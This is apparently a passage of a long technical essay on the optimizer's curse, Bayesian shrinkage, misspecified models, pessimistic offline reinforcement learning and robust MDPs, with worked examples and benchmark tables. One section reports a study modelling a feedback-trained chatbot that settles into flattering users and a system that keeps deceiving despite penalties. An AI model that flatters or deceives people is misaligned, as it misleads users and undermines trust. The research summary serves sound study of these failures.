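Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks come close to the worst case. They describe the set of policies as a pyramid, with a huge number of bad policies, many mediocre ones and a few good ones. They add that most policies are highly uncertain, because no dataset can cover them all. An agent that trusts its estimates will overrate some of these uncertain policies and pick one. Since good policies are rare, the policy it picks will probably be bad.

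Suppose an agent picks whichever option it estimates to be worth most. It knows that one option is worth exactly 2, but its estimates of the others, which are all worthless, have a standard error of 1. With one worthless option, the agent picks the good one 98% of the time. With ten it does so 79% of the time, with a hundred 10%, and with a thousand almost never. It fails despite knowing exactly what the good option is worth, and a program that has seen unlimited data from an expert but almost nothing else might fail in the same way.

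But the rarity of good options isn't enough to produce this result. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so good options are rare, and every estimate has a standard error of 1. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate out of 100, its choice is worth 1.77 on average, while the best option is worth 2.51. With 1,000 options, the average value of its choice rises to 2.29, because some good options are overestimated too. If the standard error is 3, the choice from 100 options is worth only 0.79 on average.

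The argument depends mainly on how uncertain the estimates are and whether the good options are the familiar ones. The argument probably also overstates the number of chances for error. The estimates for two policies that differ in one rarely visited state rely on nearly the same data, so they share most of their errors, and shared errors don't make either policy look better than the other. Buckman and colleagues note that researchers have often seen overestimation alongside poor performance in reinforcement learning benchmarks. That fits their account, though a poor learning algorithm could cause both.

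### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would say that the agent made its mistake before choosing anything, when it took a noisy measurement for a best guess. Suppose the agent knows that the values of its options follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that its estimates have standard error $s$. By Bayes' rule, its best guess for an option is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\left(\hat f(x) - m\right)$$

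Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards the mean, and pulls harder when the noise is large compared with the real differences between options. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by the shrunken values, and prove that this removes the optimizer's curse. This works because each option's shrunken value is its average true value given everything the agent has seen. That holds for whichever option comes top, so choosing it introduces no further bias.

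With 100 options and $\tau = s = 1$, the highest raw estimate averages 3.55. Shrinking halves it to 1.77, which is what the chosen option is worth on average. The agent will then keep a fallback worth 2 that it would have given up based on the raw estimate.

Shrinking pulls all 100 estimates toward $m$ by the same proportion, so the same option stays on top. But shrinking can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, if $m = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.2, while an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.4, so the agent switches from the second option to the first.

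This explains an odd finding by Berman and colleagues, who simulated two-treatment experiments and compared several ways of correcting the winner's estimate. When the treatments really differed, picking the one with the higher uncorrected average minimised regret. The researchers also warn that some corrections make the estimate more variable. A firm that wants confidence that a new version beats its current one may then undercommit by rejecting a real improvement.

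Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires a prior, which the agent has to get from somewhere. An agent with many similar options can estimate the prior from its raw estimates, because their variance should be about $\tau^2 + s^2$. For the 100 worthless options, that variance is about 1, all of it due to noise, so the agent would put $\tau^2$ near zero and shrink every estimate almost to zero. This method doesn't work for an agent with one unprecedented option, because it has no similar options to compare.

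A wrong prior can also make the agent expect too much or too little. If $\tau$ is really 1 but the agent takes it to be 2, it multiplies its estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and still expects 1.06 too much from the option it picks out of 100. If it takes $\tau$ to be 0.5, it multiplies by 0.2 and expects 1.06 too little, so it would pass up an option worth 1.77 for a fallback worth 1. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) reports the same kind of failure for experiments. Its standard Bayesian estimator does best when the prior is right, but gets worse as true effects move away from an assumed mean of zero, while the raw estimates get better.

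Ben-Haim's own proposal needs no prior, but it makes the agent's choice depend on the minimum value it will accept. The agent sets that minimum, then picks the option whose estimate could be furthest wrong, in units of that option's own error, before the value fell below the minimum. With the two estimates above and a minimum of 1, the first estimate can be off by one unit and the second by only half a unit, so the agent takes the first, safer option. With a minimum of 1.4, it takes the second.

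### Full Kelly on an updated belief

The same dispute came up in the comments on *Never Go Full Kelly*. The post recommends that a gambler stake less than the Kelly criterion prescribes, because his probability estimate is uncertain and because the market's odds may reflect information he lacks. A commenter named Abram replied that adjusting for the market's odds is consistent with full Kelly, because a gambler who has averaged them into his own estimate is staking the full Kelly amount on what he now believes.

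They disagreed more about the first reason. Let $K(\hat p)$ be the Kelly stake for an estimated probability $\hat p$, let $k$ be the fraction of it that the gambler uses, and let a win pay $b$ per pound. With logarithmic utility, the post's author averages

$$p\ln(1+bkK(\hat p)) + (1-p)\ln(1-kK(\hat p))$$

over the errors in $\hat p$, holding the true probability $p$ fixed. The best $k$ is then below 1. Abram called this a "God's-eye view", since the gambler never gets to hold the truth fixed. The gambler knows his estimate and is unsure of the truth, so he should put $\hat p$ in place of $p$ everywhere in the formula. The best $k$ is then exactly 1.

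Both calculations are correct, and they differ because an estimate can be unbiased without being *calibrated*. Estimates are unbiased if they average out at the truth, and calibrated if the events the gambler gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. The earlier gambler, whose true edge is always 10%, thinks it is 20% half the time and zero the other half. His estimates are unbiased, but whenever he says 20% the truth is 10%. If he learned this from his record, he could stake 10% every time and grow his money twice as fast as with half Kelly. Staking a fixed fraction of Kelly is a crude substitute for that update, because it shrinks his estimates towards zero when they should shrink towards 10%.

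Abram is therefore right that a calibrated gambler with logarithmic utility should bet full Kelly, but the gambler has to be calibrated about the bets he actually takes. The post's author described someone who gives every match a 50% chance, and who may be perfectly calibrated over a season but still ought not to bet. Abram answered that the other side knows more, so the bettor should use the odds on offer as evidence. That is a fair answer, but it requires the bettor's estimates to be calibrated given those odds. A gambler bets when his estimate differs most from the market's, which is when he is most likely to be wrong, even if he has a good record over all his forecasts.

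Abram's imaginary debate also includes a gambler with a perfect record who might be "caught off guard by a sudden change". Updating can't help if the gambler's model doesn't include that change as a possibility.

### Learning the best wrong model

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when all of a Bayesian agent's models are wrong, accumulating data concentrates its beliefs on whichever one is closest to the truth. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this closeness as the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what happens and the probability the model gives it. For the baker whose model allows only one average, the closest model uses the overall average of her wet and dry Saturdays.

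An agent that settles on the closest model can still choose badly, because that model may be inaccurate in the places that matter for the decision. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct an example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises in proportion to the dose until 90% of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. An analyst has unlimited data from randomly assigned doses, but fits a straight line through zero. The line slopes upwards, so the analyst recommends the maximum dose. The line predicts 95% of the best possible benefit at that dose, but patients get none. Half that dose would have given them 56%.

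The optimizer chooses a dose in the region where the model overestimates the benefit. Luck can't explain this, because the example has no noise. Checking the result on a second sample doesn't help, because it yields the same line. If the peak is closer to the maximum dose, the line fits better on average, but the recommended dose still achieves nothing.

Even shrinkage can create an error of this kind. In another of Bastani and colleagues' examples, refugees differ in one characteristic, which affects their chances of work equally in two cities. Nearly all past refugees went to the same city, so the data can't separate the effect of the characteristic from the effect of its combination with that city. Ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients towards zero, splits the effect evenly between the two. It then predicts a gain from matching people to cities, although matching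 has no effect. The prediction looks trustworthy because it is stable from one sample to the next.

They also built a simulation of American refugee resettlement with 43 locations, in which no assignment could raise the average employment rate. The usual method still estimated gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of refugee matching. The simulation doesn't prove that the published gains were false, and after seeing the critique, one study's research team produced new estimates that don't rely on the model and do support real gains. But it is common to judge a policy with the same type of model that selected it. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, 53 did this with their recommended policy, and 35 used the very same model.

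### Rational and trapped

In those examples the data are fixed. An agent that keeps learning also affects what it sees, so the wrong model that fits best depends on how the agent behaves. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed a theory of this, which Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply to AI systems. If an agent takes each action $a$ with frequency $\pi(a)$, its beliefs gather on the models that solve

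$$\min_\theta \sum_a \pi(a)\, D\big(Q(\cdot\,|\,a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\,|\,a)\big)$$

where $Q$ is the true distribution of outcomes, $Q_\theta$ is the model's version and $D$ is the divergence that Berk used. Actions the agent never takes have no weight, so its model can be wildly wrong about them.

Suppose the market requires the baker to bring 50, 100 or 150 loaves, and the price drops as she brings more, from £5 to £3.25 to £1.50. Each loaf still costs her £2, so she makes £150 or £125, or loses £75. In her model, bread has a single price, however many loaves she brings, and prices vary from week to week by chance. She estimates that single price by averaging the prices from past Saturdays.

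When her average is above £2, the best plan under her model is to bring 150 loaves, which lowers the average. When it falls below £2, she brings 50 and the average rises, so she keeps switching between the two. In the long run her average hovers at £2, which requires her to bring 150 loaves on six Saturdays out of seven. Her profit per loaf averages zero across Saturdays, but she loses about £43 a week because the price is always bad when she brings 150 loaves. She makes this loss while responding perfectly to the model that best fits her experience.

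If she were allowed to stay home from the market, she would stop going the first time her average fell below £2. She would then see no more prices and never discover that a small load earns £150. The same wrong model can thus leave her permanently overcommitted or undercommitted, depending on what she can learn from her fallback.

Esponda and Pouzo's theorem covers both outcomes. They call a set of actions self-justifying if each action is the best response to some belief that fits the data those actions produce. An action is *Berk–Nash rationalizable* if it belongs to such a set. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian agent will, with probability one, eventually return only to rationalizable actions. For the baker, loads of 50 and 150 form a self-justifying set together, though neither forms one alone.

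Xu and colleagues use this to model a chatbot that learns from human feedback and can't distinguish approval from accuracy. They prove that, depending on the rewards, the chatbot can settle into flattering the user or cycle endlessly between flattery and other behaviour. In their model of strategic deception, a system with a biased view of the risks can go on deceiving however severe the real penalty is. They conclude that a designer can guarantee safe behaviour only if every rationalizable action is safe.

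These theorems are about simple models of chatbots, so they apply to real chatbots only as far as the models fit. Rationalizability is also a permissive standard. It rules out behaviour that can't last but may allow much that never happens. The theory does establish that an agent can persist in a harmful mistake even when it reasons correctly and has enough data.

### Is extra caution only a patch for a bad prior?

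The Bayesian reply is correct for an agent whose models include the true one and whose prior is right. Such an agent should shrink its estimates and then commit fully to the result. Halving its stake as well would correct the same error twice. A rule of thumb like half Kelly is useful to it only when the proper calculation is too hard.

The reply breaks down for a misspecified model because Bayesian caution fades as data accumulate. The factor $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ approaches 1 as the standard error shrinks, even though the error from the model's wrong form stays as large as ever. One simple remedy is to add an allowance $b^2$ for that error:

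$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2+b^2}$$

If $b$ is as large as $\tau$, the agent discounts its estimates by at least half, however much data it has.

A Bayesian can fairly call $b$ part of a better prior. If the baker had considered that the price might depend on her load, she would have learned to bring 50. But no prior over a single price would have helped her, because two years of Saturday prices would outweigh it. A crude cap of 100 loaves would have helped, even if her model stayed wrong and she didn't know how. With the cap, she brings 100 every week, sees a price of £3.25 and makes £125.

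Extra caution also protects an agent against possibilities it has never considered, and so can't assign a probability to. It is hard to choose how much caution to add, because a good fit to past data is weak evidence about the size of errors in situations the agent has never been in. The drug analyst had excellent evidence about doses in general but made a disastrous estimate for one of them. An agent can usually tell where its experience is thin, though, so it has reason to be more cautious about unfamiliar options than familiar ones.

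## What does pessimism gain an agent that learns from a fixed dataset?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from existing records, such as hospital charts or logs of human driving. It has particular reason to be cautious about unfamiliar options because it can't try them out. A pessimistic learner therefore lowers its estimates most for the options with the least data.

### Why a high estimate survives

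When an agent that can experiment overrates an action, it tries the action, gets less than it expected and lowers its estimate. An offline learner never gets this feedback. It chooses whichever policy looks best in the records, so if it has overestimated that policy, the error remains until someone puts the policy to use.

Long tasks make overestimation worse. An action's value depends on what the agent can do afterwards, so the learner bases each estimate on its estimates for later steps. One lucky record near the end of a task can inflate the estimated value of every action that leads to it.

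Even unbiased estimates are subject to the optimizer's curse. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that with limited data only a deliberately low estimate can reduce its effect. They also work out how low the estimate needs to be. Their estimator makes the chance that a policy does worse than predicted fall at a chosen exponential rate as the records get longer, and it gives the highest estimate of any estimator that does so.

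Pessimistic estimates improve an agent's choice only if they change how it ranks its options. As Buckman and colleagues point out, subtracting the same large constant from every option leaves the ranking unchanged, so the deduction has to be bigger for some options than for others.

### Ranking by a lower bound

Suppose the records contain $n_i$ tries of option $i$, with an average reward of $\hat\mu_i$. The lower-confidence-bound rule picks the option with the highest value of

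$$\hat\mu_i - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so the rule deducts ten times as much from an option with one try as from an option with a hundred. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) sets $\beta = \sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ for $k$ options. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every option's deduction is then at least as large as its error. For 100 options and a $\delta$ of 1%, $\beta$ is about 4.3.

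Write $b_i$ for the deduction $\beta/\sqrt{n_i}$, $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$, and $j$ for the option the rule picks. If no error is larger than its deduction, then for every option $i$

$$\mu_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_j - b_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_i - b_i \;\ge\; \mu_i - 2b_i$$

The outer steps hold because each error is no larger than its deduction, and the middle step holds because $j$ has the highest lower bound. The learner's choice is therefore worse than any option $i$ by at most twice the deduction for $i$. This limit doesn't depend on how uncertain the other options are, so one good option with a long record is enough for the learner to do well.

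Suppose there are 100 options, and each try gives a reward of 1 or 0. One option has been tried 10,000 times and gives a 1 on 70% of tries. The other 99 have been tried once each, and each has a true 30% chance of giving a 1. About 30 of them will have given a 1 on their only try, giving them a perfect record.

| Option | Sample mean | Lower bound | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 10,000 tries | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.7 |
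| Unfamiliar, paid on its one try | 1 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar, didn't pay | 0 | −4.3 | 0.3 |

A *greedy* learner ranks options by their sample means, so it picks one with a perfect record and loses 0.4 per try compared with the familiar option. It avoids this loss only if none of the 99 produced a reward, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand trillion. The pessimist picks the familiar option and loses nothing. Any $\beta$ above about 0.3 leads to the same choice, so the size of the deduction hardly matters here.

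Now suppose one of the 99 really pays 90% of the time. The pessimist still picks the familiar option, so it gives up an average of 0.2 per try and never finds out. If someone later retrains it on records of its own choices, those records will contain only the familiar option.

The greedy learner does even worse in this case. The good option probably has a perfect record, but about 29 bad ones do too, so a learner that breaks ties at random picks the good one only 3% of the time. The next table shows the results when more of the unfamiliar options are good.

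| Unfamiliar options worth 0.9 (the rest are worth 0.3) | Greedy learner's average loss | Pessimist's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 99 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 of 99 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 10 of 99 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 40 of 99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 99 of 99 | 0 | 0.20 |

The greedy learner does better than the pessimist only if more than about 40 of the 99 other options are good. But the pessimist's losses are small in this table because the familiar option is decent. If the familiar option succeeded 30% of the time and the others all succeeded 70% of the time, the pessimist would lose 0.4 and the greedy learner would lose nothing.

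### Pessimism over many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the rule to an MDP that lasts $H$ steps. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state $s$ and action $a$ at step $h$, it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

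where $\hat r_h$ is the estimated reward, the middle term is the estimated average value of the next state $s'$, and $\Gamma_h$ is the deduction for uncertainty. The learner raises any negative result to zero and caps it at the most it could still earn. It then picks the action with the highest result in each state and uses that result as the state's value, $\hat V_h(s)$, when it moves back a step. Deductions therefore carry over from later steps to earlier ones. An action that leads somewhere unfamiliar gets a low value even if the action itself is common in the records.

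The deduction has to be large enough to cover the estimation error for every state, action and step at once, with high probability. When it is, Jin and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would visit. In an MDP small enough to count visits to each state and action, the deduction is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the count, as before.

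The proof splits a learner's regret mainly into overestimates along the path it chooses and underestimates along the optimal path. The overestimates, which Jin and colleagues call "spurious correlation", are the greater danger because of the optimizer's curse. The deductions remove the overestimates but add to the underestimates, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

This greatly affects how much data a guarantee requires. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with two actions at each step, and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. There are about two million state-action pairs, but the optimal policy visits only 20 of them. The pessimist's guarantee requires plenty of records for those 20. A similar guarantee for a greedy learner requires plenty for all two million, because the learner could overestimate any of them. Earlier theoretical work usually assumed such uniform coverage,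 which real datasets often lack.

The recorded runs don't have to come from a good policy. If the people who produced them mostly acted badly but took each step of the optimal path often enough, the learner can combine those steps and outperform those people. Under certain assumptions about the structure of the MDP, the bound on regret halves when the number of recorded runs quadruples.

The learner can't check whether its records meet this condition, because the optimal policy is unknown. The guarantee that Buckman and colleagues prove is still useful because it applies to every policy, not just the optimal one. If the optimal policy is missing from the records, a fully pessimistic learner still does nearly as well as the best policy that the records cover well.

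### Gridworlds and small Atari games

Buckman and colleagues tested two kinds of pessimism. An *uncertainty-aware* learner deducts more where data is scarce, as in the rules above. A *proximal* learner deducts more the further a policy departs from the recorded behaviour, however much data there is. They compared both with a greedy learner and one that only imitates the recorded behaviour.

Their first tests used an 8-by-8 grid. The program moves up, down, left or right, but a fifth of the time it goes in a random direction. Each of the 256 combinations of square and move has its own chance of a reward. In one experiment, every dataset had 2,000 steps, or about eight per combination if spread evenly, and the policy that collected them ranged from random to optimal. In another, the collecting policy acted at random half the time, and the datasets ranged from one step to 200,000. The results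 are averages over 1,000 trials.

The greedy learner did well on data from random behaviour, which covered most of the grid, and badly on data from a nearly deterministic policy, even an excellent one. Imitation showed the opposite pattern. The uncertainty-aware learner was the strongest overall and approached the optimum as the data grew. The proximal learner did somewhat better than imitation but didn't reach the optimum, because its penalty doesn't shrink as the data grow.

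The researchers then moved to four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 recorded steps per dataset. With neural networks, they tested only proximal pessimism because they knew of no sound way to calculate a network's uncertainty. The pessimistic learner matched a near-optimal policy when the data came from one, and improved somewhat on imitation when the data were more varied. In Freeway, however, the pessimistic learner barely improved on imitation, while the greedy learner played almost perfectly when trained on data from moderately random policies.

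That failure is a clear case of undercommitment, since the records held enough information for near-perfect play and the penalty stopped the learner from using it. The MinAtar results are only a rough guide because each comes from three trials and scores swung widely during training.

Other groups were building pessimism into deep learning at the same time. Conservative Q-learning, from 2020, lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data. MOPO and MOReL, from the same year, learn a model of the environment and penalise simulated steps where its predictions are uncertain. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) collects scores for such methods on 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. Conservative Q-learning averages 61.6,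 MOPO 70.3 and the best of the later pessimistic methods 83.6. MOPO does better than MBPO, its non-pessimistic predecessor, on benchmarks of this kind.

### Optimists have the same worst case

These results might suggest that pessimism is simply the right way to learn from fixed data. Xiao and colleagues challenge that conclusion. They study a single choice among $k$ options and consider every rule that ranks options by

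$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{a}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

The rule is pessimistic when $a$ is negative, greedy when $a = 0$, and optimistic when $a$ is positive, in which case it favours options that have been tried only a few times. Optimism makes sense for an agent that can explore and learn from its mistakes, but seems unreasonable for one that can't.

Yet they prove that every rule with $a$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ is *minimax optimal* up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no method has a much better worst case. The largest possible regret for each of these rules is about $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of times the least-tried option was tried.

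Suppose a learner knows that one option is worth 0.5 and has a single noisy result for another that could be worth anything from 0 to 1. A firm pessimist and a firm optimist have the same worst-case loss of 0.5. The pessimist always takes the known option and loses that much if the other is worth 1, while the optimist always takes the uncertain option and loses that much if it is worth 0.

The worst case is a crude way to compare rules, because it depends on the option with the fewest tries even when that option is irrelevant. In the example with 100 options, $n_{\min}$ is 1, so the guarantee allows a regret greater than 1 even though no learner can lose more than 1 per try. Xiao and colleagues therefore also derive problem-specific bounds.

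| Rule | When its bound on regret is small |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Some good option has many tries |
| Optimistic | For some good option, all the worse options have many tries |
| Greedy | Some good option has many tries, and so do all the worse ones |

The pessimist's condition is usually the easiest to meet. To show how much easier, they suppose that $m$ of the $k$ options have unlimited data, the rest have one try each, and every set of $m$ options is equally likely to be the well-sampled one. The pessimist's bound is then better than the optimist's with probability at least

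$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

If 5 of 10 options are well sampled, there are 252 possible sets of well-sampled options. The only exception is the set of the five worst options, so the probability is at least 1 − 1/252, or 99.6%. With two options, one of them well sampled, the guaranteed minimum is only one half.

The figure of 99.6% overstates the pessimist's advantage because it compares bounds, not actual losses. The optimist's bound assumes that the optimist may pick the worst of the five barely sampled options. If the optimist picks one of them more or less at random, it gets a better option than the pessimist about one time in six. The researchers also ran simulations that measured performance directly. Pessimism and optimism each won on half of the two-option problems, but pessimism's share quickly approached 100% as the number of options grew.

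The argument so far assumes that every set of options is equally likely to be the well-sampled one, which is rarely true of real records. If competent people produced the records, good options will have been tried more often than bad ones, and the case for pessimism is even stronger than the calculation suggests. But in simulations with 100 options, optimism did best when the data contained few tries of the best options and many of everything else. A company whose records mostly describe practices it now wants to abandon is closer to that situation.

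Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. With two options, a rule that favours one makes very few mistakes when that option is better, but no single rule can do this for both options. On some problems, the ratio of a rule's regret to the lowest achievable regret grows without limit as data accumulate. In the problems they construct, however, both regrets shrink towards zero, so the difference between them does too.

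They do find a standard by which pessimism wins. It divides a learner's regret by the difficulty of the problem, defined as the average error that someone who already knew the best option would make in estimating its value. The pessimist's worst ratio is at most a constant times the square root of a logarithm of the amount of data, while greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit.

Both versions of the 100-option example fit this pattern. When the familiar option is the best, the average of its 10,000 results is typically off by about 0.004, so the greedy learner's loss of 0.4 is about a hundred times that error. When the best option is worth 0.9, a single result is off by 0.18 on average, and the pessimist's loss of 0.2 is about the same size.

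This standard penalizes an agent less for missing a good option when the dataset has few records of it, which is exactly the mistake a pessimist makes. It therefore suits a designer who already thinks such mistakes are forgivable, but gives little reason to think so. It also resolves an apparent conflict with Jin and colleagues, who prove that pessimism is minimax optimal for a class of MDPs. Their lower bound also divides regret by the uncertainty along the optimal path, so regret again counts for less when the dataset covers the optimal policy poorly.

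### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

Pessimistic learners' success on benchmarks sometimes has little to do with estimating value. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in datasets for a simulated robot that has to hop forward quickly without falling. They set every reward to zero in one version, used random rewards in another, and negated the true rewards in a third. The pessimistic learner often did better than the policy that had produced the data, and occasionally better than it did with the true rewards.

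The way the data was collected explains this. A recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are of robots that stayed upright. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything outside the recordings, including what follows a fall, so it prefers behaviour that keeps it within them for a long time. For this robot, that means staying upright and hopping forward. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves almost as if it had a rule never to leave the data, so the rewards hardly matter if every policy that obeys the rule is good.

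They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms, and the failures support their account. In the datasets for another robot, the half-cheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so its length doesn't show how well the robot ran. Learners with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation on these datasets. They also did worse than learners with true rewards on datasets that mixed many different policies, because an agent could stay within that data by behaving badly as well as by behaving well. Conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with wrong rewards on every dataset for a two-legged walking robot.

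These results make the benchmark scores of pessimistic algorithms harder to interpret. An algorithm may score well because it estimated values well, or only because staying close to the data was a good idea. Li and colleagues suggest also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to distinguish between these explanations.

The results also suggest that the usual advice to collect varied data may not apply when the learner has the wrong rewards. Narrow data may then work better because it leaves the learner few ways to go wrong. Variety helps when the rewards are right because the data are more likely to cover the optimal policy.

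This gives a designer who doubts the reward function a good reason to use pessimism. The researchers also deleted every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and ran ordinary pessimistic learners on what remained. These did about as well as the best specialised safety method for each task, and mostly kept unsafe behaviour low. But the protection depends on the recorded behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favour behaviour the user doesn't want, even the correct rewards may not produce what the user wants.

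### Averaging over models instead

Bayesian shrinkage also discounts thin evidence, without a special penalty. In the 100-option example, suppose a Bayesian agent starts out thinking that every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After one success with an unfamiliar option, it would raise its estimate for that option to only 2/3. That is below the familiar option's 0.7, so for a single choice it would pick the familiar option, as the pessimist does.

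Pessimistic and Bayesian learners behave differently when they choose repeatedly and see the results. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with 100 choices between two options. The dataset covers only the first option, which pays half the time. A pessimistic learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty chooses the first option all 100 times, regardless of what the second is worth. Their Bayesian agent tries the second option for a while, then settles on whichever seems better.

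Suppose ten tries are enough to tell which option is better. If the second option gives a reward 90% of the time, the Bayesian agent earns 90 on average and the pessimist earns 50. If it gives a reward 10% of the time, the Bayesian agent earns 46 and the pessimist still earns 50. The Bayesian agent risks only 4 to gain 40 because it can stop once it sees that the second option is bad. An offline learner normally can't correct an overestimate, but this agent can once it is in use.

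For larger tasks, Ni and colleagues built a system called NEUBAY. It trains 100 models of the environment on the same data and learns a policy that does well on average across them, whereas a pessimistic method would prepare for the worst of them. The policy uses the history of the current run to adapt as it learns which model fits. Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and compared its average scores with those of the best pessimistic method on each benchmark.

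| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic rival |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, narrower data, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through mazes, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the object-handling tasks and the mazes, NEUBAY is compared with the best rival that also learns a model of the environment. NEUBAY is behind on all four averages, though it set new records on 7 individual datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. This pattern fits the theory, since pessimism can do the most harm when the recorded behaviour is poor.

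The researchers also added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY without changing anything else. For the last two benchmarks, these averages leave out datasets where the system scored zero.

| Penalty | Walking and running | Same, narrower data | Handling objects | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
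| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

On average, then, a small penalty helped little with walking and running, and a large one hurt performance. The comparison favours no penalty, because the researchers had chosen the other settings to suit that case. The effect also varied widely between datasets. On one of the hopping datasets, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

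NEUBAY has a safeguard even without a penalty. It stops an imagined run when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. Making this cut-off stricter caused the system to overcommit, although a stricter cut-off seems more cautious. With the strictest one tested, the average score for walking and running fell from 80.1 to 22.5. When a run stops early, the learner has to fill in the rest with its own estimate of future value, which tends to be much too high. Longer runs depend more on predicted rewards, which were more accurate.

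The case for dropping pessimism is therefore strongest when the data are poor and the agent can recover from a few bad trials. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing the penalty back where safety is critical, since the agent may not survive its first mistake.

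## What does planning for the worst plausible model gain, and what does it cost?

An agent that might not survive its first mistake needs a plan that works before it has learned which of its models is right. One way to find such a plan is to solve a robust MDP, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case over an uncertainty set of plausible models:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi,P)$$

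Here $P$ is a complete set of transition probabilities, $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set, and $J(\pi,P)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if $P$ is true, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes a typical uncertainty set, which lets each estimated probability be wrong by up to some radius. The radius can be larger for transitions that the agent has seen less often. Researchers often picture the minimum as the choice of an imaginary opponent who sees the policy and then picks the model under which it earns the least.

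### A single gamble

Suppose an agent can take a sure 3 or a gamble that wins 10 or loses 10, and it estimates its chance of winning the gamble at 0.8. The gamble is then worth 6 on average, so an ordinary planner gambles. A robust planner with radius $r$ assumes the chance is $0.8-r$, so it values the gamble at $6-20r$ and switches to the sure option when $r$ exceeds 0.15.

| True chance of winning | Average value of the gamble | Regret from gambling | Regret from taking the sure 3 |
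|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 5 | 0 |

If the estimate was right, the robust planner gives up 3, half of what it could have had. Researchers call this loss the price of robustness. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how large and how likely the errors are. If the true chance is either 0.8 or 0.4, the sure 3 is better on average only when the probability of 0.4 is above 3/8. If the true chance is either 0.8 or 0.6, the probability of 0.6 has to be above 3/4.

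The estimate might also be too low. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, the average regret is 0.5 for gambling and 3.5 for the sure option. The gamble's expected value rises linearly with the chance of winning, so only the average chance matters. A risk-neutral agent with calibrated estimates therefore gains nothing on average from planning for the worst. An agent does gain if its estimates tend to be too high, for instance because it chose the gamble that looked best among many.

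A robust planner that can adjust its stake cuts back gradually. Suppose the earlier gambler's 60% estimate for his coin could be off by five percentage points. He plans for 55% and stakes 10% of his wealth, which is half Kelly. Compared with the full Kelly stake, this lowers his growth by 0.0051 per bet if the chance is 60% and raises it by the same amount if the chance is 55%. Doubling the right stake still loses four times as large a share of the best growth rate as halving it. But the best growth rate is also four times as high at 60% as at 55%, so the absolute losses are the same.

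### Why prepare for the worst?

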